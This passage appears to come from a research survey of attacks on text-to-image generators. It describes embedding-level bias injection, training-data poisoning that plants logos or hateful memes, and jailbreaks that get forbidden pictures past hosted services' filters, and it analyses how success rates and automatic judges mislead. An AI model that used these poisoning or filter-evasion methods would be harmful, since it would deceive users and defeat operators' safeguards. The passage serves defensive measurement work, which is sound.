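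A weakness at any step lowers the share of bad pictures that users correct. If they see 90% of the faults, find the cause of 70% of those and fix 90% of the ones they understand, they correct only 57%. To reach the 95% in the earlier example of expected harm, they would need to succeed about 98% of the time at each step. Users can also discard a picture without understanding what went wrong, which prevents most of the harm but leaves them without a picture.

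### Seeing a change of mood

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made Stable Diffusion's pictures gloomier or more cheerful without touching the prompt. They asked GPT-4 for 200 neutral descriptions of people and a second version of each with adjectives added, so that a picnic in the park became a chaotic picnic in an untidy park. They then calculated how the adjectives shifted the embeddings and added that shift to the embedding of whatever the user typed:

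mood shift = average of (embedding with adjectives − embedding without)

altered embedding = user's embedding + w × mood shift

Here w is a set of weights that a small network chooses for each prompt, so that the change is strong enough to work without spoiling the picture. In one example, the change makes a woman talking on the phone beside some bananas close her mouth slightly and look more serious. The phone and the bananas remain, so the picture still matches the request.

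Huang and colleagues showed 24 people pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, and asked which was more likely to contain an implanted bias. They compared their method with a simpler version that made the same shift for every prompt, and with adding the adjectives to the prompt itself.

| How the researchers changed the mood | Picked the altered picture | Picked the normal picture | Not sure |
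|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives in the prompt | 57.5% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| Same shift for every prompt | 47.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Shift adjusted to each prompt | 35.8% | 35.7% | 28.5% |

With the adjusted shift, people did no better than guessing. The paper describes the 35.8% as the probability that a user perceives an altered picture as biased, but this is misleading because participants only compared pairs of pictures, choosing one or saying they weren't sure. The near-exact tie is also partly luck. Each person judged 20 pairs, which gives 480 answers at most, so the study could have missed a real gap of about seven percentage points.

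When asked which picture was more negative, participants picked the altered one 67.3% of the time and the normal one 8.9%. Most of them could therefore see the difference in mood, but they didn't take a serious face, which is normal in pictures, as a sign of tampering.

This attacker has to control the service or supply the model, because the change happens after the text encoder has read the prompt. The results are useful evidence about what people perceive, but they don't show that someone could get the same results by changing a prompt. People found the altered pictures easiest to pick out when the researchers changed the prompt instead.

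### Seeing a logo

In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) poisoned a model's training data by adding pictures designed to change what the model learns. A model may start to draw a shape that appears in many of its training pictures, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Jang and colleagues first tested this by training a model on pictures of a toy in various places, with captions that didn't mention the toy. The model then added the toy to a campfire scene.

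The attack uses a company's logo in place of the toy. A program finds a spot where a logo would look natural, such as the front of a bag, and blends the logo into the picture's style. The attacker then shares the collection online and waits for people to train their own models on it.

The researchers asked human judges to act as if they were choosing training pictures. Each judge was warned that some pictures had been manipulated, then saw 25 altered pictures and 25 originals, one at a time. The judges flagged few of the altered pictures, although they easily caught logos that the researchers had pasted in at random. The researchers had left out pictures such as smooth snowfields, where a logo would have stood out, and this made the attack harder to detect.

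These judges were looking at the training pictures. To test pictures from the poisoned model, Jang and colleagues showed people the logo and asked whether it appeared in them. They used only pictures in which their software had already found the logo, and people agreed with the software 85% of the time. So people can usually find these logos when they know what to look for. The study doesn't show whether a user who asked for a backpack would notice an unfamiliar logo on it. Many would probably assume it belonged there, since real backpacks often have logos.

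Users could notice the logo if it appears repeatedly. When every training picture contained it, the logo appeared in 45% of the pictures made by a model trained on a large general collection. If each picture has an independent 45% chance, a user who makes four has a 61% chance of getting the logo at least twice. When only a quarter of the training pictures contained the logo, it appeared in 10.5% of the results, which lowers the chance of getting it at least twice in four pictures to 6%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to accept that the logo will appear in far fewer pictures and advertise less.

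### When poisoning gives itself away

Poisoning can also affect prompts that the attacker never meant to target. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023, presented at USENIX Security in 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion on copies of a hateful meme captioned "a photo of a cat". For each of the four memes they tried, twenty copies were enough to make the model produce pictures that closely resembled the meme when asked for a cat.

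However, requests for a dog, an airplane or a truck also started to produce the meme. Wu and colleagues traced this to how similar the model's pictures of each subject were to its pictures of cats before the attack. The more similar they were, the more the poisoning affected that subject. Even trucks were similar enough to be affected, though a person would hardly think of a truck as similar to a cat.

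The damage also appeared in a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real photographs, which rose from 40 to 92 with one antisemitic meme (higher is worse). Wu and colleagues argue that the owner of a service might notice such effects and refuse to use the model, in which case no user would be harmed.

This is reassuring only if the attacker is careless. When the researchers added one ordinary, correctly captioned picture of a dog, the model again drew normal dogs, airplanes and trucks, but requests for a cat still produced the meme. The measure fell to 49. The study relied on automatic measurements and the researchers' own inspection of the pictures, so it doesn't show how often a real operator would catch either version.

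A user who has never come across the meme in such a picture may see a strange cartoon and try again, while a member of the group it targets may recognise the insult immediately. Automatic filters can miss it too. Stable Diffusion's safety checker rated one of the four memes as safe, and a classifier that was over 90% accurate on unsafe pictures in general was only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

### How raters differ from users

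Unlike users, raters in these studies know that somebody may have tampered with the pictures, and their only task is to check them. The participants in Huang and colleagues' study could also compare the altered picture with the normal one, while a user sees only the altered one. A user rushing to finish a presentation will probably catch fewer subtle changes than these people did.

Unlike raters, users know what picture they wanted. A rater who sees a serious woman with a phone can't tell that the user imagined her laughing, and may accept a picture that the user would reject at once. A rater also loses nothing by missing a fault, while the user is left with the faulty picture.

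It is hard to say which effect is larger, and it probably depends on the fault. Users should be better than raters at noticing a wrong object because they know what they requested, but raters should be better at noticing a faint logo or a change of mood because they have been warned. Researchers could settle this by giving people a real task, secretly altering some of their pictures, and recording which ones they hand in. They would have to explain the deception afterwards, as is common in psychology.

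### Working out what went wrong

A user who sees a fault may think that the request was unclear, the model is bad at this kind of picture, or the random starting noise was unlucky. An attack is a far less likely explanation, because ordinary failures are much more common.

Users struggle with image generators even without an attacker. *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users often couldn't tell whether a bad result came from their own input or from the model. Most of the eight artists and hobbyists interviewed for the paper relied on trial and error. One, who makes posters for a coffee shop, described the process as "all try and fail". Another didn't understand half of the terms on the screen and just typed in what seemed to be the text box.

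Participants in *RePrompt* (2023), who used DALL·E 2, also found it hard to understand when and why the model failed. Some concluded that AI couldn't understand human language accurately. Current models follow instructions much better, so their users may have more reason to blame themselves rather than the model.

This uncertainty helps an attacker who wants to stay hidden, since the victim will probably attribute the bad picture to chance. It helps less if the attacker alters reference pictures to damage an operator's reputation, because some users will blame their own prompt instead of the operator.

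Sometimes users can tell from the picture itself that the prompt has failed. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes how a model may produce a stock picture unrelated to the request when the prompt contains a word it can't interpret. For example, the Tagalog word "pagpag", for a dish made from leftover food, can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. An experienced user who recognises the stock picture knows that the model couldn't interpret the prompt and that the wording has to change, but a less experienced user may give up.

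Many prompt attacks leave no such clue. If someone adds the word "ball" to a request for a bat, a user who wanted the animal gets a good picture of a baseball bat. The picture looks like a competent response to a slightly different prompt, so the user has to reread the prompt to find out what went wrong.

### How often people try again

Usage logs record what people did when nobody was asking them to look for faults. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2023) grouped millions of prompts from several systems into sessions, which ended when a user was inactive for 30 minutes. The median session contained four prompts on Midjourney and five on Stable Diffusion, compared with one in web search.

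Much of this activity had nothing to do with errors, so the number of prompts in a session is a poor measure of how often people fix bad pictures. People replaced "man" with "woman", "dog" with "cat" and "red" with "blue", apparently to see what would happen. One user submitted the same prompt about 1,000 times. A few replacements clearly corrected mistakes, such as a misspelled word.

In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) tried to separate repeated attempts at one picture from moves to a new idea. They used a program to group consecutive prompts that shared enough words, drawing on about 170,000 Midjourney prompts from early 2023. The groups averaged 1.58 prompts, so by this measure most people tried once or twice and then stopped or moved on to something else. But each prompt produced four pictures, so even a user who tried once had some choice.

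Midjourney users could request a larger version of a picture, which usually meant that they liked it. They did so for 25% of the prompts, or an average of 0.4 prompts per group, so in at least 60% of the groups the user never requested a larger version. Some of these people may have kept a small picture, and others were probably just playing. Still, the figures support the idea that people discard generated pictures freely, though they give less support to the idea that people keep trying until the picture is right.

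A more recent experiment better shows the effort involved when someone has a goal. In *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026) gave 128 people a task such as designing a logo or a poster. Half wrote and revised their own prompts, while the other half answered questions by choosing among sample pictures, and a program turned their answers into a prompt.

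The people who wrote their own prompts made an average of 8.06 pictures, compared with 4.88 in the other group. They were also less satisfied with how well the system helped them get what they had in mind, giving it an average of 18.2 out of 28, compared with 21.8 in the other group. One complained that the picture wasn't improving although they kept adding to the prompt, and another felt that the model had ignored some of the prompts. Many didn't get quite what they wanted, even with up to 15 minutes, a fast model and no attacker.

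Newer services also let people correct a picture by asking for changes. *What to Edit Next* (2026) includes an audit of 100,000 pairs of consecutive requests in conversations about pictures. In 80.1% of the pairs, the second request introduced something the first hadn't mentioned and made sense only with the latest picture in view. At least 23.9% of all follow-up requests concerned a particular object in the picture. This is good evidence that people who continue a conversation look at what they get. The audit doesn't show how many of them were fixing a mistake, because a user who asks for a blue car may have been happy with the red one.

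In all these logs, a user who doesn't notice a fault looks the same as a user whose picture has no fault, because both keep the picture and leave. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), for example, analyzed how people made pictures with Google's Gemini in early 2026. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of the conversations and looked at none of the pictures, so they could measure what people asked for but not what they received. Frequent repeat requests may suggest that people were dissatisfied, but a low number could mean either that the pictures were good or that people missed what was wrong with them.

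### Whether rewording removes the cause

Trying again helps only if the user changes whatever caused the fault. Xie and colleagues found that people usually kept most of the prompt unchanged. Between one prompt and the next, they added, deleted or replaced a median of three terms on Midjourney, where the median prompt was 20 terms long, and five on Stable Diffusion, where it was 26.

Suppose one bad word is hidden in a 20-word prompt, and the user replaces three words at random each time. The chance of removing the bad word is 15% on the first try and 39% after three tries. Real users don't choose at random, so they will do much better when the bad word is obviously connected to the fault. They may do worse when it isn't. For example, if an object is missing from the picture, they may rewrite the words that describe it and leave the bad word at the end of the prompt.

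The table shows what it would take to remove each kind of cause.

| Cause of the fault | What removes it | Would a typical retry do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling or extra noun | Correcting or deleting the word | Usually, if the user rereads the prompt |
| Look-alike letter from another script | Retyping that word | Only by chance |
| Meaningless suffix | Deleting it | Yes, if the user realises it doesn't belong |
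| Prompt-improving service with a hidden slant | Using the original prompt without the service | No. The service slants the new prompt too. |
| Altered reference picture | Using another copy | No, if the user changes only the words |
| Poisoned or altered model | Using another model | No |

For the last row, Wu and colleagues tested rewording directly. They poisoned a model with the caption "a photo of a cat", and it still produced the meme when they changed the words around "cat". Huang and colleagues' shift in mood applies to every prompt, so no wording avoids it completely.

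People also tend to add words when they retry a prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that in the longer groups of Midjourney prompts, later prompts were longer and had more stock phrases such as "highly detailed", although prompts that started out long often became shorter. Adding words doesn't remove the bad one, but new details about the object can still help, since Stable Diffusion was harder to mislead when the prompt was a long description. Stock phrases probably wouldn't help because they don't describe the object.

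*PromptMap* (2025) describes how people lose track of what they have tried, reach dead ends and repeat earlier attempts. A user who returns to an old prompt because it gave better lighting may also bring back the word that caused the fault.

The simplest remedy is to start a new conversation and type the request from memory. This removes look-alike letters, stray words and anything else that came with a copied prompt. Few users have a reason to do this unless they suspect the wording.

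Better tools could make the cause easier to find. Wen and colleagues' program keeps a list of everything the user appears to want, which the user can edit before making a picture. If somebody had added a ball to the request, it would probably appear there as a separate item. But the researchers warn that users can only remove a bias they recognise, and they may miss one that is subtle or matches their own assumptions.

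### Faulty pictures that people published

People sometimes publish pictures with obvious faults. In February 2024 the journal *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a review article about sperm stem cells with figures made in Midjourney. One showed a rat with impossibly large genitals and labels such as "testtomcels". Readers made fun of it on social media, and the journal retracted the article within days.

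The authors and people at the journal had looked at this picture. According to the publisher, one of the reviewers objected to the figures and asked for changes, but the authors didn't respond and the journal published the article anyway. The article credited Midjourney for the picture. The first two steps had therefore succeeded, but the third failed because nobody made sure that the authors replaced the figure.

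In November 2025, *Scientific Reports* also published a generated figure full of nonsense words, in an article on diagnosing autism. The journal later retracted that article too. Both journals have several people check each article before publication, far more checking than most pictures get.

In other cases the publisher may not care. The organisers of Willy's Chocolate Experience, a children's event in Glasgow in February 2024, advertised it with generated pictures of a candy wonderland that contained gibberish such as "exarserdray lollipops". Families bought tickets anyway and arrived at a nearly empty warehouse. The buyers either missed the gibberish or didn't see it as a warning.

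These cases show that seeing a fault isn't enough to stop it. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because they became famous for how absurd the faults were. A diagram with one wrong label would attract much less attention and might stay in print for years. We also don't know how many bad figures reviewers and editors have stopped, because those are never published.

### When nobody looks

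Some companies now let software make and publish pictures on its own. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta's advertising tools had replaced one of menswear company True Classic's best ads, which showed a young man, with a generated picture of a cheerful grandmother. Nobody had attacked the system. Anyone at the company would have spotted the problem immediately, but the software showed customers the new picture first.

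There seems to be no public count of how many generated pictures are published without review. An operator's records wouldn't provide one, because a program's request looks the same whether or not a person reviews the picture later. The advertising case shows that unchecked publication happens at a large company, but it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

A business could use a second model to check the pictures, though Jang and colleagues' results suggest that it would catch some faults and miss others. When GPT-4o checked training pictures one at a time, it rejected those with hidden logos about as often as clean ones. When it was given several pictures together and asked about the whole set, it could find the repeated logo. Newer models would probably do better, but comparing pictures should still help, because one logo on one bag is not suspicious.

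A person could also check a sample. Suppose a shop generates 10,000 product pictures and 50 of them are bad. Someone who looks at 200 chosen at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one bad picture, and would then know to check the rest. Sampling works less well if the attack affects only one product. If all 50 bad pictures show the same backpack, the person may find one and conclude that only that picture is bad.

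Checking every picture can be practical. At five seconds each, 10,000 pictures would take about 14 hours. That is a lot of work for a shop that replaces its pictures every day, but not for one that replaces them once a year. A business that leaves its pictures unchecked has usually decided that looking for obvious faults isn't worth the effort.

### Whether an unnoticed change does any harm

A change too slight for anyone to notice may also be harmless. A user who gets a slightly more serious face or an unknown logo on a bag still has a usable picture, so the harm to one person from one picture seems close to zero. An attacker who wants to influence people this way needs many pictures.

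Huang and colleagues accept this, since they are concerned that long exposure to biased pictures could change how people think. Jang and colleagues make a similar argument about logos, citing the mere-exposure effect, which is people's tendency to like something more after seeing it repeatedly. Neither group tested whether its own pictures changed anyone's opinions or purchases. The argument is plausible for logos, because companies pay a great deal to display them. It is more speculative for mood, because people see gloomy and cheerful pictures from many other sources every day.

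Even a tiny effect could add up across many pictures. If one slanted picture in 100,000 changes what somebody buys, a user who makes 1,000 slanted pictures has about a 1% chance of being affected. A service that slants 100 million pictures, a fortieth of what people make with OpenAI's services in a week, would change about 1,000 purchases.

Few attackers can reach that many people. The operator of a large service could, as could the supplier of a popular model or prompt-improving service. Someone who posts an altered prompt for others to copy would probably reach far fewer. Of the 1.8 million different Stable Diffusion prompts that Xie and colleagues examined, fewer than 1% had more than one user, and only 182 had ten or more. The most widely shared was the single word "dream", with 133 users. These figures include only exact copies, so they leave out people who copied a prompt but changed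 what it depicts.

A large campaign is also easier to detect, because more people can count the brands or the gloomy faces. An attacker could make detection harder by slanting the pictures only for certain users. Huang and colleagues describe a provider that chooses its victims by their internet addresses, so a tester in another country would find nothing wrong.

The argument that unnoticed changes are harmless also fails when people rely on a picture for information. A user may not know enough to see that a wiring diagram is wrong, and even a single reader who follows it could get hurt. A first-aid poster that shows the hands in the wrong place on the chest could injure the first person somebody tries to save. The argument does hold for pictures like a slightly gloomy birthday card, which does no damage if nobody notices.

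## Tests of deployed services: what a success rate measures

Someone who wants a forbidden picture checks every result and keeps the ones that worked, so the objection that users would notice a bad result does not apply here. Researchers keep finding prompts that get past the filters of hosted services, but it is much less clear how often such prompts succeed. For OpenAI's DALL·E 3 alone, researchers have reported success rates from zero to more than 80%, partly because they count different things.

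### Who decides that a picture is forbidden

Most tests produce too many pictures for people to check, so researchers use an automatic judge. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual judges with human labels. The research team's own members sorted about 1,300 pictures from several services into three groups: no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes.

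The table shows each judge's precision and recall on pictures that might contain nudity. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that people also called explicit, and recall is the share of explicit pictures that the judge flagged. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, and InternVL2 is a general model that answers questions about pictures. The last column shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers gave strict written criteria.

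| Service | NudeNet: precision / recall | InternVL2: precision / recall | Gemini: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 67% / 8% | 35% / 79% | 67% / 70% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 17% / 5% | 29% / 95% | 56% / 91% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 71% / 24% | 33% / 95% | 68% / 71% |
| Leonardo.ai | 88% / 55% | 70% / 83% | 87% / 76% |

People found 53 explicit pictures among the 189 from DALL·E 3. NudeNet caught about four of them. InternVL2 caught about 42 but also flagged about 78 pictures that people didn't consider explicit.

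Both judges did much better on Leonardo.ai, where forbidden requests succeeded far more often. This is probably a selection effect. A strict service blocks the pictures that software easily recognises, so the ones that get through tend to be hard for other software to recognise too. A judge that works well on an unfiltered model may therefore be nearly useless on a hosted service.

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If v is the true share of forbidden pictures, a judge will report

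reported rate = recall × v + false alarm rate × (1 − v)

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pictures are forbidden, and the judge catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag 8 forbidden pictures and about 50 harmless ones, so the measured success rate will be nearly 6% when the true rate is 1%.

The problem gets worse when a program uses the judge to search for better prompts. The program gets the same reward for a forbidden picture as for a harmless one that the judge misclassifies as forbidden, so it may learn to produce the harmless kind. Even with the improved Gemini judge, about 45% of the DALL·E 3 prompts counted as successes failed the human check.

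The human labels aren't perfect either. The team had little written guidance, and its members agreed only moderately on nudity (0.46 to 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). They agreed less on violence, self-injury, suicide and hate (0.24 to 0.38). Some of these cases depend on context, such as whether a red liquid looks like blood.

### Why the earlier rates fell

Kharlapenko and colleagues then reran several earlier attacks. Three of these had published success rates of 96% to 100% on open models, and the reruns came within a few percentage points of those rates. On DALL·E 3, none of the three produced a violation that people confirmed.

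The originally reported success rate for a fourth attack, RPG-RT, was about 31% on DALL·E 3. In the new run, NudeNet classified 17 of 33 prompts (52%) as successful. The calibrated Gemini judge classified only three of the 990 pictures (0.3%) as successful.

The fall from 52% to 0.3% exaggerates the difference, because 52% is a share of prompts and 0.3% is a share of pictures. Each prompt had 30 tries. Even if the three accepted pictures came from three different prompts, the success rate per prompt would be 9%, so the change of judge still removed most of the apparent success.

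The test by Kharlapenko and colleagues is better evidence about what these attacks can do now than about what they could do when they were new, so its low figures don't prove that the earlier researchers were wrong. Operators update their filters, and the team says that prompts that once worked have often stopped working. The team also lacked some of the original prompts and code, and had to replace language models that now refuse to help.

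### The rates that remain

The researchers' own attack first sent each service 2,500 requests to learn what kinds of prompts worked, then 1,500 more to exploit what it had learned. Each prompt got three tries and counted as a success if at least one picture was a violation. In the second stage, the human-verified success rates for female nudity were 13.3% on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2.

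For the other categories, the researchers mostly multiplied the automatic rate by the judge's precision instead of checking every flagged picture. On GPT-Image-2, for example, the judge classified 38.1% of the graphic violence prompts as successes, and its precision was 50%, so the adjusted rate is 19.1%.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
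| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Hate or dehumanising content | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |

The adjustment seems reasonable, since for nudity it would have given rates within about three percentage points of the human-verified ones on all three services. But agreement was lower for these categories, so their rates are less certain. The table also shows that 3.3% is GPT-Image-2's best result, so it shouldn't be used to represent the service as a whole.

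Even the 3.3% figure is approximate. At three pictures per prompt, 1,500 requests cover about 500 prompts, so the rate reflects only about 16 successes. With so few, chance alone could easily move it between 2% and 5%. If we counted pictures instead of prompts, the rate would be between 1.1% (one forbidden picture per successful prompt) and 3.3% (all three forbidden).

### Thirty prompts for one picture

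A success rate of 3.3% may sound low, but a failed prompt costs the attacker very little. If every prompt has the same independent chance p of success, an attacker needs 1/p prompts on average, and the chance of at least one success in n prompts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 3.3% success rate, an attacker needs about 30 prompts on average to succeed once. The chance of succeeding is 63% within 30 prompts and 95% within 90. At three pictures per prompt, 30 prompts produce 90 pictures, which would cost about $2.25 at 2.5 cents each. The average is seven or eight prompts for DALL·E 3 and ten or eleven for Nano Banana 2.

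This leaves out the 2,500 requests of the first stage, which would add about $60 at the same price. Some of those requests were useful in themselves, because 1.5% of the first-stage prompts also succeeded on GPT-Image-2. If the first attacker shared what they learned, others could skip most of the search.

However, the prompts may not be independent. Suppose one idea in ten works a third of the time and the other nine never work. The average success rate is still 3.3%, but someone who picks one idea and tries it 30 times has only a 10% chance of success, because they have probably picked one that never works. Someone who picks a new idea each time has the same 63% chance as before, and someone who recognises a promising idea and returns to it can do better. The calculation therefore overstates the risk from attackers who stick to one idea and may understate the risk from those who adapt.

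The operator can also stop the attempts. Suppose every failed prompt has a chance q of getting the account suspended. An attacker who continues until one thing or the other happens will succeed first with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

If each attempt has a 3.3% chance of producing a forbidden picture and a 1% chance of getting the account suspended, an attacker has a 77% chance of succeeding before suspension. If the chance of suspension per attempt is 10%, the attacker's chance falls to 25%. Monitoring can therefore prevent most successes without improving any filter, though it works less well if the attacker can easily open another account.

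Operators say little about when they suspend accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), which covers the product built on GPT-Image-2, mentions wider monitoring and enforcement but describes suspending accounts only for biological misuse. Kharlapenko and colleagues made thousands of requests to each service through its developer API, so any limits they faced did not end the test early. An ordinary chat app customer might get fewer tries.

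The harm from one success also depends on what the attacker wants. Anyone who wants a generic nude picture can already make one at home with an unfiltered model, so getting one from a hosted service adds little harm. But one convincing sexual picture of a particular woman can hurt her badly. The test measured nudity in general, so attempts to make such pictures of a real person could succeed more or less often than the attempts in the test. The test also counted pictures that raters called borderline as failures, though such a picture could still humiliate the person it shows.

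### Getting past the filter is not enough

An attack can get past every filter without producing a harmful picture, because the altered prompt may no longer ask for anything forbidden. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) measured these two outcomes separately. They ran five attacks on 400 forbidden requests, using several open models behind a prompt filter and a picture filter. The bypass rate is the share of prompts that got past both filters. The human-verified success rate counts only those that also produced a harmful picture.

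| Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Got past both filters | Also gave a harmful picture, checked by people |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.0% | 8.0% |
| PGJ | 51.8% | 5.5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.0% | 6.8% |
| MMA | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5% | 0.0% |

DACA's bypass rate is about eight times SneakyPrompt's, but the two are nearly equal at producing harmful pictures. Most of the prompts that DACA got through the filters did the operator no harm, so a paper that reported only the 57% bypass rate would greatly exaggerate the danger.

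The automatic judge here, GPT-4o, gave success rates within a percentage point of the human-verified ones, unlike the judges in the DALL·E 3 tests. But for no model or attack was the human rate higher than the automatic one. This suggests that people checked only the pictures the judge had flagged. If so, the human rate leaves out any harmful pictures the judge missed.

The choice of prompts can lower a success rate as well as raise it. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly harmful prompts, 36.3% turned out to be safe or irrelevant. If 36 of 100 prompts are harmless and an attack succeeds on 16 of the other 64, its success rate is 25% on the harmful prompts but 16% on the whole collection.

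Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* with a collection of 6,432 risky prompts in six main categories and 14 subcategories. Each prompt comes with the reasons it is risky, and a model that can interpret images uses those reasons to judge the results. They used the collection to test eight generators, nine defence methods, five safety filters and five attacks. So JailbreakDiffBench is better for learning whether an attack achieves more than the forbidden request alone, and T2I-RiskyPrompt is better for learning which kinds of risky request a generator handles badly.

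T2I-RiskyPrompt criticises older collections for containing too many ineffective prompts, and its own prompts are meant to be effective. Using effective prompts makes testing more efficient, but it also raises the success rate, as with the strong prompts that RT2I-Bench collects. Six-CD keeps a prompt only if at least four out of five pictures are unsafe, according to *InGuard* (2026). A model that fails on most of these prompts could still be safe for nearly everything people ask of it.

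*InGuard* also points out that most such collections record how often a prompt produces a risky picture but not how severe the risk is. A mildly gory film poster and a realistic picture of a murdered child could therefore each count as one success. To estimate expected harm, researchers would have to weight each success by the damage it could do.

### What developers publish about their own services

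Developers can test their services with all the safeguards in place and see the pictures that the filters blocked. OpenAI did this for Images 2.0 in April 2026, using prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. An automatic grader decided which pictures broke the rules by taking the consensus of ten judgements. The service has a standard mode and a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request before it generates the picture.

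| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures made | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Of these, missed by the safeguards | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of rule-breaking pictures | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In thinking mode, the safeguards missed rule-breaking pictures three times as often, but a forbidden prompt was slightly less likely to succeed. The thinking model often produces a safe picture in response to a forbidden request, so the safeguards have fewer rule-breaking pictures to catch. The 12.5% miss rate shows how much the service depends on the model to avoid making rule-breaking pictures, while the 0.8% success rate is closer to how often an attacker would succeed.

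These figures also show how well two safeguards work together. In standard mode, the picture check missed 12.7% of the rule-breaking pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 2.9%. Both missed 3.9%, so their misses overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance. In thinking mode, the expected figure is 12.0% and the actual figure was 12.5%. A second check can therefore add a lot of protection when it examines something different from the first.

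However, an automatic grader made all these judgements. Ten judgements reduce random errors, but they don't correct a mistake the grader makes every time. If the grader and the safety monitor both classify a forbidden picture as harmless, the evaluation counts it as a safe result. A sample checked by people outside the company would show how often this happens.

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 reports that the service showed a forbidden picture for 1.09% of test prompts with one of its two models and 1.41% with the other. The rate for Images 2.0 in the same test was 1.64%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The April card gave a rate of 0.9% for Images 2.0, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards had presumably changed between the two tests. Even two rates from the same company for the same product may therefore not be comparable.

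The rates differed between categories. For sexual content, they were 0.52% and 1.04%, because the service blocked most of the pictures that the model would have made. They were highest for requests related to wrongdoing, at 2.86% and 3.27%. OpenAI warns that its test prompts don't represent ordinary use. If 1 in 10,000 of the 4 billion pictures a week came from a deliberate attempt of this kind and 1% of those attempts succeeded, people would get 4,000 forbidden pictures a week. There is no public figure for the actual share of pictures that come from such attempts.

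A low success rate may also mean that ordinary users have more harmless prompts refused. In Jin and colleagues' tests of prompt filters, GPT-4o caught 91% of harmful prompts but also flagged 55% of harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.1% of the harmless prompts but caught 44% of the harmful ones. An operator could get an excellent safety score by refusing half of all requests, so a success rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals.

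Other developers publish less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for Nano Banana 2, gives detailed scores for picture quality and describes several kinds of safety testing, but gives no success rates. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes safety only as broadly consistent with that of the previous version. Outsiders can't use these cards to tell which service is safer.

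### When the prompt looks harmless

An innocent-looking prompt can produce a violent or sexual picture. An attacker might write such a prompt to hide what they want. Another user might write the same words, wanting only what they describe, and be upset by the result. Researchers usually use the same name for both cases, but the second user is a victim, and there may have been no attack on the service.

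*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) was a public contest to find these prompts. Participants typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made which. They chose a harmful picture and explained what was wrong with it. The categories of harm were sexual images, graphic violence, stereotypes, and hate or harassment. In one typical failure, a spilled drink or sauce looked like blood.

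The first round, in 2023, produced more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures, about 1,500 of them with detailed human labels. Of the 214 people who tried the site, 88 submitted something. Five professional raters checked each submission. On test questions, the raters were 92% accurate in judging whether a picture was safe and 82% accurate in judging whether a prompt was safe, so even trained people may disagree about which requests are harmless.

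The 10,000 pairs came from participants who were looking for failures, could revise their prompts as often as they liked, and had a dozen pictures to choose from each time. The contest shows that many different innocent-looking prompts can cause failures, including some that automated searches might not have found. It doesn't measure how often failures happen to people who aren't looking for them.

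*ART*, a system that Li and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model to write prompts that appear safe and other models to check whether the resulting pictures are unsafe. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried its prompt-writing models on a recent open generator behind a strict filter and found no violations that people confirmed. They also tested the detectors that *ART* uses as judges. One flagged every explicit picture in the nudity sets, but also nearly all the non-explicit ones. *ART* may still have found real violations on the unfiltered models it was designed for, but people need to check its results before treating them as a success rate.

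Newer services still have the problem. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* describes a 2026 investigation, reported by the BBC, in which researchers got violent and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT by making small changes to a humorous prompt, without openly asking for such content. Because the researchers changed the wording deliberately, this too is evidence that failures exist, but not that ordinary users often encounter them.

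The same failure rate affects ordinary users and attackers very differently. Suppose a harmless-looking prompt produces a disturbing picture 1% of the time. An ordinary user who makes four pictures with it has about a 4% chance of seeing one, while an attacker who makes 300 has about a 95% chance. Attackers can also use the worst prompts anyone can find, so their success rate doesn't measure the risk to ordinary users, which depends on the prompts people normally write. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 normal prompts cause this kind of harm, researchers would need a random sample of about 30,000 such prompts with no failures.

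## Incident records: what harm has occurred and whether it needed an attack

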